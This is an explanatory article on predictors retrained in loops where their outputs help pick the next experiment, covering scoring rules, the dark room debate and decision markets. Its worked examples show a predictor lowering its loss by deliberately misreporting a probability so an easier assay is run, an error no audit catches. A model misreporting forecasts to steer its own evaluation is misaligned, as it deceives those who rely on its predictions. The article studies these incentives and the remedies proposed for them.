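# Incentives of a predictor retrained on data its own outputs helped select

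## How a predictor, an experiment selector and retraining form a loop

A predictor is a model trained to output probabilities for the results of experiments or the truth of statements. In some laboratories and simulation projects, a selector (a fixed rule, a program or a person) uses those outputs to help choose the next experiment. The laboratory or project runs the experiment, and developers add the result to the training data and retrain the predictor on the enlarged set. In this retraining loop, a predictor's outputs influence the data that later versions learn from, and often the data people use to evaluate them.

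Some experiments have results that are easier to predict than others, so a predictor's measured error would fall if the selector chose more of the easy ones, even if the predictor itself did not improve. This seems to give the predictor an incentive to influence the selection. Researchers disagree about whether training ever leads a predictor to do so, and much of the disagreement depends on details of how the loop runs.

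### One turn of the loop

Researchers call such a loop active learning when the aim is a more accurate model, and Bayesian optimisation when the aim is to find the best candidate, such as the strongest-binding molecule. *ALF* (Surana, Hawkins-Hooker and colleagues, 2026) presents software that handles both and breaks each round into four steps. The program first fits the predictor, called the surrogate, to all the labelled examples collected so far. An acquisition function, which is the selector, then uses the predictor's outputs to score new candidates. An oracle, meaning whatever source the campaign treats as ground truth, supplies results for the top-scoring candidates. Finally, the program adds those results to the training set and starts the next round.

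The share of the data that the selector controls varies widely. In the demonstrations by Surana and colleagues, each campaign began with 5,000 labelled examples and added 25 in each of ten rounds, so the selector had picked fewer than one in twenty of the final examples. The antibody-design loop in *Probabilistic Steering of Generative Priors for Lab-in-the-Loop Antibody Optimization* (2026) starts from a single measured parent sequence. Each round, it refits its predictor to all measurements and steers new proposals towards sequences with a high predicted probability of improvement. A model's outputs therefore help select every data point after the first.

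The oracle is often a computation. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a review, describes a loop in which a genetic algorithm generates molecules, quantum-chemical calculations supply their properties, and three neural networks retrain on the growing data to guide the next generation. The review describes loops that run entirely on physical results as rare. It gives the example of a search for battery electrolytes in which researchers made and tested about ten candidates in each of seven rounds and found four new solvent chemistries that rival the best existing ones. Robots can do some of this work. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a closed-loop yeast laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, where a system built on language models and automated reasoning recommends experiments and evaluates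 the outcomes.

What the selector maximises matters a great deal for the incentive question, and LLM-AutoSciLab, a discovery system from 2026, has an unusually explicit answer. Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-AutoSciLab*, use language models to propose several candidate laws for, say, the rate of an enzyme reaction. A fitting program adjusts the constants in each law to the data so far. The selector then looks for experimental settings where the fitted laws disagree most, which it measures as the standard deviation of the logarithms of their predictions:

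$$\Delta(x) = \mathrm{Std}\big(\log_{10}\hat f_1(x), \dots, \log_{10}\hat f_K(x)\big).$$

A setting scores high if three laws predict rates of 1, 10 and 100 there, and close to zero if they predict 9, 10 and 11, because measuring there would do little to distinguish the laws. Once a measure of confidence in the leading law passes 0.9, the selector switches to experiments that reduce the remaining uncertainty within that law.

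The system recovered the correct form of the law in 35.1% of cases on a benchmark of simulated enzyme reactions, compared with 31.6% for the best competing method. On a benchmark of altered physical laws, the figures were 67.6% and 24.5%. The language models' weights stay fixed, so only the fitted laws are retrained. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that the accumulated data may be biased towards the regions the selector chose more often. To guard against this, they refit each law on random resamples of the data and distrust laws that change a lot. This tests how stable each fit is, but it cannot supply results from settings the selector never chose.

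A selector of this kind chooses experiments on which predictions diverge, which is roughly the opposite of choosing easy ones. But it still relies on the predictions to find those experiments, so if all the candidate laws agreed about some setting and were all wrong, the selector would have no basis for testing it.

### Log loss and the two assays

The usual way to score a probability is log loss. If a predictor outputs probability $q$ that an experiment will succeed, the loss is $-\ln q$ when it succeeds and $-\ln(1-q)$ when it fails. Lower is better, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the true probability of success is $p$, the expected loss is

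$$-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q) \;=\; H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q).$$

Here $H(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ is the entropy of the result, a measure of how unpredictable it is. The other term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the extra expected loss from outputting $q$ when the true probability is $p$. It is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise, so the expected loss is lowest when the predictor outputs the true probability, and it then equals the entropy.

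*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a strictly proper scoring rule as one that gives forecasters their best expected score only when they state what they actually believe.

Suppose two laboratory tests, assay A and assay B, succeed with probabilities 0.95 and 0.6. A predictor that outputs exactly these probabilities has the lowest expected log loss possible without further information, which is 0.199 nats on A and 0.673 on B. Its expected loss on B is therefore more than three times its expected loss on A. A rather poor predictor that outputs 0.8 for A has an expected loss of only 0.292 on that assay, far below the best achievable on B.

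Suppose a laboratory runs the assays equally often. The perfect predictor's average loss is then 0.436 nats. If the selector shifts to running A nine times in ten, the average falls to 0.246 nats. Developers who watch only the average will see an improvement of over 40%, even though the predictor has not changed.

Weather forecasters have long faced this problem, since some places and seasons are easier to forecast than others. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same situations. Otherwise, differences in scores reflect both how predictable the situations were and how good the forecasts were. The traditional remedy is a skill score, which rescales a forecaster's result so that a reference forecast gets 0 and perfect foresight gets 1. It helps only if the reference is well chosen. With a coin-flip forecast of 0.5 as the reference,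 the perfect predictor scores 0.71 on A and 0.03 on B, so A still looks far better. With each assay's own success rate as the reference, it scores 0 on both. Skill scores are also generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper, so they can reward a forecaster for reporting probabilities it doesn't believe.

All of the loss in the example so far is noise, which more runs of the same assay can't remove. Real predictors also have loss from lack of data, which more runs can remove. Suppose a new predictor has no data on either assay and outputs 0.5 for both, with an expected loss of 0.693 each time. Enough runs of B would lower its loss on B to 0.673, a gain of 0.020. Enough runs of A would lower its loss on A to 0.199, a gain of 0.495. The predictor therefore gains more at first from data on A, the more predictable assay. Once its loss on A has fallen to 0.199, a laboratory that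 keeps running A will still get good scores but no new information.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) defines the reducible part of a model's uncertainty as the amount that unlimited further data would remove on average. It shows that this amount depends on the policy for gathering the data, so the line between noise and ignorance is not entirely fixed. If the policy only ever runs A, ignorance about B never goes away unless results on A bear on B.

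How much an experiment can reduce the expected loss also depends on what it measures. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) distinguishes between uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, uncertainty that only a richer kind of data would remove, and noise. Suppose B's success rate of 0.6 is the average over two equally common kinds of reagent batch, good ones that succeed 95% of the time and poor ones that succeed 25% of the time. A thousand more runs would leave the expected loss at 0.673, but a quality test on each batch would lower it to 0.380.

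A selector therefore needs a suitable measure of uncertainty. If it always picks the assay whose result has the highest entropy, it will run B indefinitely, even when the predictor already has B's rate exactly right. The common alternative is expected information gain, which subtracts an estimate of the noise from the entropy and so scores both assays at zero once their rates are known. In active-learning experiments by Bickford Smith and colleagues, it produced better predictors than entropy did.

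### Influence on the choice, influence on the result

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a model's data distribution caused by the model's own outputs. Their running example is a news recommender whose developers score it on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender could cause this shift in two ways. Its choices might drive away readers with unpredictable tastes, which changes who is in the data, or they might change what a given reader likes, which changes how the same case turns out.

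In the laboratory, a prediction that leads the selector to run A instead of B changes which experiment takes place, but B's probability of success is still 0.6. A prediction can also change the result. For example, a technician who sees 0.95 next to assay A may prepare the samples carelessly, and the success rate may drop to 0.9. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a "Scientist AI" that would predict without pursuing goals, gives the example of election forecasts that sway the election.

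When a prediction affects only the choice of experiment, each experiment has a fixed true probability, and the predictor can be right about it. When the prediction affects the result, the true probability depends on the output, so several outputs may prove correct, or none. A retraining loop requires only that predictions influence the choice of experiment, and most of the argument about incentives concerns that case.

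In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) carefully distinguish a single training run from a series of runs, two things that are easily confused. In their design, each run trains on a fixed dataset that the predictor's outputs cannot alter during the run. If people later observe the consequences of using the predictor, those observations can enter only a larger dataset for a subsequent run. They conclude that the current training signal gives no reward for manipulating future data.

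That seems right for a single run. But when a laboratory retrains every month on a growing dataset, the average loss can fall over successive runs because the experiments got easier. Whether this matters depends on whether anything besides the data connects the runs. For instance, a developer who keeps whichever of several models had the lowest error last month favors models that were given easier experiments.

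### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

Krueger and colleagues distinguish several senses in which a predictor can "have an incentive". An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the score. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the learner actually does so. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*.

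Whether the incentive exists depends on how people score the predictor. If they average the loss over whatever experiments the laboratory ran, shifting experiments from B to A improves the score, as the fall in average loss from 0.436 to 0.246 shows. If they score every model on a fixed test set, half A and half B, the shift alone does not improve the score.

Whether training reveals this incentive depends on the method. In the recommender example, a learner that gets no information about how its choices affect the mix of readers cannot learn to drive some of them away, even though doing so would improve its score. Changing the training procedure could expose that connection without changing how the score is calculated. Krueger and colleagues set out to test this possibility.

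A model's behaviour alone is weak evidence of whether an incentive has been revealed to it. A model may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it is too small, has too little data, or simply by chance. Krueger and colleagues also point out that a behaviour may occur incidentally, with no incentive behind it. If a laboratory's data drifts towards assay A, the drift does not by itself show that an incentive led the predictor to cause it.

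There are three views of the retraining loop. The most worried view is that the incentive is real and dangerous, because a capable enough model trained to reduce prediction error may learn to influence the world it is meant to describe. A second view is that ordinary gradient training does not pass the incentive on to the model, because each update lowers the loss on examples already collected and treats those examples as fixed. A third view, compatible with the second, is that the loop can cause harm without any incentive, because a selector that acts on an imperfect predictor's outputs will gather skewed data whatever the training rewards.

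## The dark room problem and the pull toward predictable data

Cognitive scientists have argued for years about whether a system that only minimises prediction error would seek out the most predictable surroundings. They are discussing the brain, but the first view of the retraining loop raises the same worry, since it holds that a predictor has a real incentive to steer toward predictable data. Their replies also help separate what applies to a trained predictor from what applies only to animals.

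### Surprise and the dark room

Predictive processing is a family of theories on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the error. The broadest of them is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, which covers all living things. It uses "surprise" in a technical sense, for the negative logarithm of the probability that an organism's model $m$ gives to a sensory input $s$:

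$$-\ln p(s\mid m).$$

Surprise is the same quantity as log loss. An input with a probability of 0.95 under the model has a surprise of 0.05 nats, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a surprise of 3.00 nats. Organisms cannot calculate surprise directly. According to the free-energy principle, they instead reduce free energy, which they can calculate and which is never smaller than the surprise.

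An organism can reduce surprise by revising its model until the model predicts the input, or by acting until the input matches the model. The second method creates the dark room problem. In a dark, silent, unchanging room, a model can soon predict every input perfectly. An organism whose only aim is to reduce surprise should apparently find such a room and stay there, but animals don't do this.

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem*, discuss this in a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Thornton poses a dilemma. If the probabilities in the formula are the frequencies of raw sensory data, the best policy is to go to the least stimulating place and never move. If they come from whatever interpretation of the world the organism has, the dark room is no longer inevitable,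 but almost any behaviour reduces surprise under some interpretation, so the principle looks true by definition.

Friston replies that the puzzle comes from confusing two quantities. $H(s)$ is the entropy of the input itself, which is close to zero in the dark. $H(s\mid m)$ is the average surprise of that input to a creature with model $m$, and this can be high in the dark. Suppose a creature's model gives a 1% probability to total darkness in any waking hour and divides the rest equally among ten daylight scenes. A dark hour then has a surprise of 4.6 nats and a daylight hour only 2.3, so the creature lowers its surprise by leaving the dark, even though daylight is more varied. Friston adds that some animals have evolved to live in caves, and for them the dark is not surprising.

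*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* makes the same argument, calling the dark room problem a misunderstanding of what "surprise" means. It adds that a reason to avoid dull places does not by itself give an agent a reason to look for new ones.

The reply is incomplete, though, because the creature in the example could stay where it is and learn. If it revised its model after every dark hour, darkness would soon hardly surprise it. So the reply works only if the creature has expectations that experience does not simply overwrite, and Friston holds that evolution supplies them.

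Thornton is not satisfied, and imagines four robot cameras at a football match that all minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. When a blob of pink pixels appears, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the image, and another does nothing. A third wanders off and ends up in front of a tartan flag in a back room. The last identifies the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that only one of the possible models has the lowest average free energy, and that evolution or a designer would select it. Clark objects that the average depends on the environment and the period it covers, and that the theory specifies neither. A laboratory that ranks predictors by average loss has the same problem, because it must choose which experiments to average over.

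### The charge of triviality

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, begin with the obvious replies. One is that hunger would give a person reason to leave the room. But hunger in a dark room is very easy to predict, and they cite the philosopher Colin Klein's point that it gets steadily worse until the person dies. Another is that curiosity would give a person reason to leave, which might be right if exploring now improves prediction later. But people also dance, give to charity and ride rollercoasters, and it is not clear that any of this makes them better at predicting.

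The remaining reply, from Friston, is that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't linger in them. Sun and Firestone accept that this explains why the organism leaves the room, but object that it would explain any other behaviour equally well. People would dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare the reply to the behaviourist B.F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it "self-reinforcing". Noam Chomsky objected that such explanations are either false or so flexible that they explain nothing.

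Two replies appeared in the same journal. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, argue that organisms hold "optimistic predictions", for example that their blood glucose will stay adequate even during a famine. An organism holds some of these with such confidence, or "precision", that it responds to a mismatch by acting instead of revising the prediction. This confidence can shift, so that in a hunger striker, social or ideological expectations temporarily outweigh bodily ones. Van de Cruys and colleagues consider the theory highly testable, because once a researcher has specified an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, all its behaviour must follow from reducing long-term error. But Sun and Firestone think a theorist can adjust those initial expectations to fit any behaviour.

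Sun and Firestone's rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), adds an intravenous drip and a thermostat to the dark room. This "Homeostatic Room" meets every bodily expectation, yet people still seem unlikely to stay. Defenders could reply that people also make optimistic predictions about seeing friends and going on hikes. Sun and Firestone argue that what counts as optimistic would then depend on what a person wants, and the theory was supposed to explain behaviour without wants. Pessimistic predictions are also a problem. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may bring less cash to make the prediction false. If predictions drove action as the theory requires, her prediction should make her drink more.

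Even some defenders of the framework dislike the appeal to optimism. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that a creature suited to the dark would also count as optimistic for expecting to sit there, even though seeking out uninteresting states is hardly optimistic.

The other reply relies on exploration. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue that an organism that plans ahead has to minimise *expected* free energy, which covers a whole sequence of future actions and observations. This quantity contains a term that rewards expected information gain. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) gives a formula for the term, which in slightly simplified notation is

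$$\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\Big[D\big(q(\theta\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(\theta\mid\pi)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is a plan of action, $o$ is an observation it might lead to, $\theta$ is whatever the organism is uncertain about, and $q$ represents its beliefs. $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far an observation would move those beliefs, and the formula averages it over the observations the organism expects. In a dark room that the organism already understands, nothing it sees will change its beliefs, so the term is zero. The term is larger for a plan that involves leaving, even if leaving raises prediction error for a while.

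Sun and Firestone respond that "long-term" could mean a day, a lifetime or the history of a species. They add that a terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip is not investing in better predictions. Seth and colleagues had already conceded that their approach may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail. They regard the free-energy principle as a framework for generating testable hypotheses rather than a testable hypothesis itself.

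A more technical doubt is whether the information term arises naturally from the mathematics, as Seth and colleagues say it does. Three of the reply's four authors had earlier written *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020), which argues that the more natural extension of free energy into the future has no such term. Expected free energy equals that extension minus the expected information gain, so the drive to explore comes from how theorists chose to define the quantity. Work on its foundations continues, and in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2026), Champion, Bowman and colleagues try to formalise how its different versions could follow from a single definition.

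Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, conclude that the two replies belong to two different theories. The optimistic version explains action with predictions alone but leaves much behaviour unexplained. The version with expected free energy explains more, but it reintroduces desires by scoring plans partly by preferred outcomes, so a creature can believe it is in one state while wanting to be in another. If Junker and colleagues are right, error minimisation alone isn't enough to make the organism leave the dark room. The organism also needs either predictions that resist revision or a separate preference for certain outcomes and for information.

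Using a simulated agent, Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, trace the paradox mainly to a belief inherited from traditional cognitive science, that agents should encode accurate models of the world. An organism that can get by on inaccurate predictions has less reason to prefer a place it could predict perfectly. This may help with animals, but it does little to resolve the problem for a trained predictor, because developers train it to be accurate.

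### What carries over to a trained predictor

Neither of the two replies that might explain why an animal leaves the dark room applies to a predictor. A predictor has no body or evolved expectations that would make dull data surprising, and log loss includes no bonus for information. If a laboratory runs only assay A, the test that succeeds 95% of the time, and retrains the predictor on the results, the predictor learns to give success a 95% probability and its average loss settles at 0.199 nats. An assay that always succeeded would bring the loss close to zero.

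A predictor takes no actions of its own. Under the free-energy principle, learning and action minimize the same quantity, but in a retraining loop they are separate. Training lowers the loss on results the laboratory already has, while a selector chooses the next experiment by a rule that may reward something else. If nobody uses the predictor's outputs, they cannot shift its training data toward easier cases, however much that would lower its loss.

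Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov argue in *Predictive Minds* (2023) that this passivity is a matter of degree. The outputs of large language models already change the world, for example when people publish them on web pages or carry out plans that a model suggested. According to the paper, these models mostly lacked a fast way for such effects to return as training data.

They expected developers to close this gap. In the loosest version of the loop, text that one model wrote ends up on the internet and then in the next model's training set. In a tighter version, developers fine-tune a model on its conversations with users, and in the tightest, they update it continuously. The loop also gets tighter as successive models share more weights and as the model influences more of the data. By the last measure, the antibody-design loop that starts from a single sequence is far tighter than a campaign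 that adds 250 results to an initial 5,000.

Kulveit and colleagues predict that a model in a tight enough loop would learn to change the world to match its predictions, without anyone trying to make it more agent-like. They say this requires successive versions to be similar and capable enough to "self-identify" with one another.

This is the most direct form of the first view of the retraining loop, but its support is theoretical. Kulveit and colleagues derive the prediction from active inference, the part of the free-energy framework that deals with action, and report no experiment that tests it. Active inference assumes that the system acts to reduce its prediction error, which is the point in dispute for a predictor in training. In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, the dark room argument gives good reason to think an incentive toward predictable data is *present* whenever developers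 score a predictor on whatever experiments were run, but much less reason to think that training *reveals* the incentive to the predictor.

### Which data each selector rule favours

A predictor can end up with very dull or very noisy data, depending on the selector's rule. This can happen even if the predictor has learned nothing about influencing the selector and doesn't misreport its probabilities to do so.

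*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes two extremes of predictability. An agent with a camera that always stays in the dark can soon predict its input completely, while an agent in front of a screen of white noise can never predict what it sees. The noise is highly surprising by the usual information-theoretic measure, but the agent can't learn anything from either input.

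The two assays from the earlier example are mild versions of these extremes. The predictor already knows the success rates of A and B but is unsure about that of a new assay, C. It gives a 75% probability to a success rate of 0.9 and a 25% probability to a success rate of 0.1, so its overall probability of success for C is 0.7. The table shows the predictor's expected loss on one run of each assay, in nats, divided into noise and expected information gain.

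| Assay | Probability of success | Expected loss | Noise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.325 | 0.286 |

A selector that chooses the lowest expected loss runs A every time. The average loss looks excellent, but the predictor never gets data on C. Few developers would write this rule on purpose, but a rule that favours experiments likely to succeed also picks A. The two rules differ on an assay that nearly always fails, which is just as predictable as one that nearly always succeeds.

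A selector that prefers high expected surprise keeps running B because its results are noisy, and again leaves out C. Rewarding the actual prediction error after each run has much the same effect, because B's errors remain large on average. One of the earlier systems Schmidhuber lists, from 1990, rewarded prediction error. A 1991 version rewarded improvements in the predictor instead.

A selector that ranks assays by expected information gain runs C. One success would raise the predictor's probability that C has the higher rate from 75% to 96%, and one failure would lower it to 25%. As results accumulate, the expected gain from C falls toward zero. All three assays then score close to zero, a sign that the laboratory should look for a different experiment.

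Schmidhuber's own proposal rewards the progress a predictor actually makes, measured by how many fewer bits it needs to encode all its past data. A selector that follows measured progress may well start with easy data, since a new predictor gains more at first from A than from B. Once progress on A stops, the selector switches to other data. An early preference for predictable experiments can therefore be harmless, but it is a sign of trouble if the selector keeps choosing them after the predictor has stopped improving.

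*Artificial Agency Program* (2026) takes the same view of curiosity and stresses that curiosity depends on what an agent can currently sense and model. For example, the difference between the good and poor reagent batches used in assay B is noise only to a laboratory that has no quality test.

Expected information gain avoids both extremes only if the predictor's estimates of its own uncertainty are roughly right. Suppose the predictor wrongly treats the variation between B's batches as uncertainty about a single fixed rate, and assigns equal probability to 0.95 and 0.25. Its probability of success for B is still 0.6, but the expected information gain is now 0.293 nats, slightly more than for C. The selector runs B, and will keep choosing it as long as the predictor makes the same error.

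Overconfidence has the opposite effect. If the predictor is wrongly certain that C's success rate is 0.7, C's expected information gain drops to zero. Expected information gain then no longer favors running the one assay that would expose the error, so the data can narrow even without any incentive.

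## How forecasts that decide which experiment runs reward misreporting

Economists and computer scientists have studied a version of the retraining loop in which the forecasters are people. A company pays experts for accurate forecasts about several options, then uses those forecasts to choose one. This can reward an expert for misreporting, and the same mathematics applies to any model that maximises the same score. This work is the most rigorous support for the view that the incentive to steer toward predictable data exists.

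### Proper scoring rules and forecasts without results

A strictly proper scoring rule, such as log loss, gives the best expected score only to an honest report. Let $S(r,p)$ be the expected score of a forecaster who reports probability $r$ while believing that the true probability is $p$, with higher scores better. A strictly proper rule then satisfies

$$S(p,p)\ >\ S(r,p)\quad\text{for every } r\neq p.$$

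A scoring rule is merely proper if other reports can match the honest report's expected score but never beat it. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that paying an expert five dollars whatever happens is proper, though it gives her no reason to be accurate. The Brier score, the negative of the squared difference between forecast and result, is strictly proper.

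No strictly proper rule gives an honest forecaster the same expected score on every experiment. Gneiting and Raftery showed that under any such rule this expected score, $G(p)=S(p,p)$, is a strictly convex function of the forecast $p$, so it cannot be constant. For log loss, $G$ is negative entropy. Another strictly proper rule might narrow the gap in expected score between assay A (success rate 0.95) and assay B (0.6), but it could not close the gap between every pair of experiments.

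If the laboratory runs every experiment in the forecast, the forecaster can't change which results count, so its best policy is to be honest about each. Honesty is no longer guaranteed to be the best policy once the forecasts also decide which experiment the laboratory runs, because a forecast about an experiment that is never run has no result to score it against.

### A false report about assay B

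Suppose the selector runs whichever assay has the higher predicted entropy, and the laboratory scores the predictor by its log loss on that assay. If the predictor has both success rates exactly right and reports them honestly, the predicted entropies are 0.199 nats for A and 0.673 nats for B. The selector therefore runs B, and the predictor's expected loss is 0.673 nats.

If the predictor instead reports 0.96 for B and stays honest about A, the predicted entropy of B drops to 0.168, just below that of A, so the selector runs A and the expected loss falls to 0.199. The false report would have produced an expected loss of 1.312, almost twice the honest figure, if the laboratory had run B, but the laboratory runs A instead.

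An audit would not catch this, because only the forecast for A has a result to compare it to, and that forecast is exactly right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) calls such a set of forecasts observationally correct but not counterfactually correct. In the paper's example, a forecaster predicts a terrible jam on a road with erratic traffic, so drivers take a more predictable road instead. The forecaster scores well on that road, and nobody finds out that the jam forecast was wrong.

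How much the predictor can gain by misreporting depends on the selector's rule. A selector that picks experiments likely to succeed would run A even if the reports were honest, so the predictor would gain nothing by misreporting. The conflict is most direct when the selector picks experiments with uncertain results, because those are the ones on which the predictor scores worst.

### What decision markets showed

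The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. Traders forecast what will happen under each of several options, the decision maker picks the option with the best forecast, and the organiser cancels the bets on all the others. In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm were the first to show formally that this scheme can reward false forecasts.

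In an example from Boeken and colleagues, one action has a 50% chance of a good outcome and another has a 25% chance. The decision maker takes whichever the expert rates as more likely to succeed. An honest expert leads the decision maker to the first action and expects a log score of −0.693. If the expert instead reports 20% for the first action, the decision maker takes the second, which is half as likely to succeed, and the expert's expected score rises to −0.562. The same incentive appears in their version with the Brier score, where the false report raises the expected score from −0.25 to about −0.19.

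Othman and Sandholm also proved that if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that a single expert leads them to the option they would prefer if they knew the truth. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so nobody has to specify in advance which outcomes are good.

Paying experts for improving on the previous forecast, instead of for raw accuracy, still rewards misreporting. It removes the built-in advantage of easy options, because the previous forecast for those was probably good too, but it gives experts a reason to steer the decision toward options where they know something the market does not. Chen and colleagues show this with the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever looks likelier to make a profit. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert agrees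 about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If she reports this, the company invests in wind, and she earns nothing because she has not improved the wind forecast. If she reports 1/3 for solar but claims that wind has no chance at all, the company invests in solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

Boeken and colleagues extend the impossibility result beyond decision makers who pick the best-looking option. Sometimes every nearly correct set of reports leads to the harder experiment. To get the easier one chosen, a forecaster then has to distort even the report that the laboratory will check, and may still score higher than by reporting honestly. They prove that no ordinary scoring rule, meaning one that uses only the forecast for the chosen option and its result, prevents this for every way of choosing. That holds even if the choice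 is partly random.

### Dividing the score by the chance of selection

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), Chen, Kash and colleagues found a remedy. The decision maker gives every option some chance of being selected, then divides the score by the chance that the chosen option had.

The proof takes one line. Let $r_a$ be the report for experiment $a$, $p_a$ the true probability, and $L(p_a,r_a)$ the expected loss if the laboratory runs it. The selector runs $a$ with selection probability $d_a(r)$, which may depend on all the reports. The expected weighted loss is

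$$\sum_a d_a(r)\cdot\frac{L(p_a,r_a)}{d_a(r)}\;=\;\sum_a L(p_a,r_a).$$

The selection probabilities cancel, so the expected loss no longer depends on how a report changes which experiment the laboratory runs. The expected loss is now a sum of ordinary losses, one for each experiment, and honest reporting minimises each one.

Suppose the selector runs the assay with the higher predicted entropy nine times in ten and the other assay one time in ten. The table shows the predictor's expected loss, in nats, when it reports honestly and when it falsely reports 0.96 for B.

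| Selection and scoring | Honest reports | False report for B |
|---|---|---|
| Always the higher predicted entropy, unweighted | 0.673 | 0.199 |
| 0.9/0.1 split, unweighted | 0.626 | 0.310 |
| 0.9/0.1 split, weighted | 0.872 | 1.511 |

Randomizing the choice of assay isn't enough to make honesty the best policy. With the 0.9/0.1 split, the laboratory tests the false report one time in ten, and the expected penalty is too small to outweigh the gain from running A the rest of the time. The predictor can lower its expected loss further by distorting both reports. If it reports 0.915 for A and 0.916 for B, the selector still favours A, and the unweighted expected loss is 0.291. For honesty to become the best policy without weighting, the laboratory would have to run the assay with the lower predicted entropy about 40% of the time, whereas with weighting any chance above zero is enough.

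Weighting makes the score more variable. Under honest reports, the 0.9/0.1 split runs A one time in ten and multiplies its loss by ten, so a single failure of A adds 30 nats to the score. The standard deviation of the score from one round is 2.07 nats, compared with 0.31 without weighting. It would take roughly 430 rounds of each policy for the honest average to beat the false one by two standard errors. If the laboratory cut the smaller chance from 10% to 1%, honest reports would still have the better expected score, but the standard deviation would rise to 6.7 nats and one failure of A would add 300 nats.

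Chen and colleagues prove that no scoring formula avoids this trade-off. Suppose an experiment has no chance of selection and two forecasters disagree only about that experiment. No result can distinguish them, so no score can strictly reward both for reporting what they believe. A scheme that strictly rewards honesty must therefore give every experiment some chance of selection. As any of those chances approaches zero, the most the organiser might have to pay grows without limit.

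They also doubt that human decision makers would keep to the scheme. A manager choosing between two software developers would occasionally have to hire the slower one just to keep the forecasters honest, which they call "simply not credible behavior". A laboratory could follow the scheme more easily, because an extra run of a dull assay is usually cheap and a program can draw the experiment at random and record the exact selection probability. The scheme has to divide by this probability, which is unknown when a person chooses by judgement.

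At least one research team has used the scheme to choose real experiments. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024), Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 published online experiments would give the same result when repeated. The traders knew that the team would repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices and the 12 with the lowest, plus two drawn at random from the other 17. The team divided payoffs by each study's chance of selection, which means multiplying by 8.5 for a study in the middle group, where the chance was 2 in 17.

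Ten of the top 12 studies replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12. The correlation between price and outcome was about 0.5, which the team calls suggestive evidence because it missed their strict threshold for significance. So the forecasts seem to have been informative, and the scheme is practical. But the team ran no comparison market without the random draw, so we can't tell whether the weighting made anyone trade more honestly.

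### Competition between predictors

Another remedy needs no randomness, but it needs at least two predictors. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, scores each predictor by how much it beats its rivals on the experiment that takes place. In terms of loss, predictor $i$ out of $n$ receives

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}L_j\;-\;L_i .$$

The scores always add up to zero. If the laboratory runs an easier experiment, every predictor's loss falls, and the changes cancel. A predictor can raise its score only by being more accurate than its rivals.

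The selector also needs a rule for handling disagreement between predictors. In Hudson's main theorem, it considers only the most favourable forecast for each option, which is the one with the highest entropy if the selector prefers uncertainty. Suppose two predictors forecast the assays, and one reports 0.96 for B while the other reports its honest 0.6. B's highest predicted entropy is still 0.673, so the selector runs B, and the first predictor loses by 0.639 nats in expectation. If both report 0.96, the selector runs A and each predictor's expected payoff is zero. Either predictor could then switch to 0.6, which would make the selector run B, and win by 0.639 nats in expectation, so the shared false report is not stable.

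Hudson proves that this works in general. Honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning that no predictor can gain by being the only one to change its reports, and in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the option they would choose if they knew the truth. A companion theorem shows that, among symmetric rules, only scores of this zero-sum form can achieve this. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

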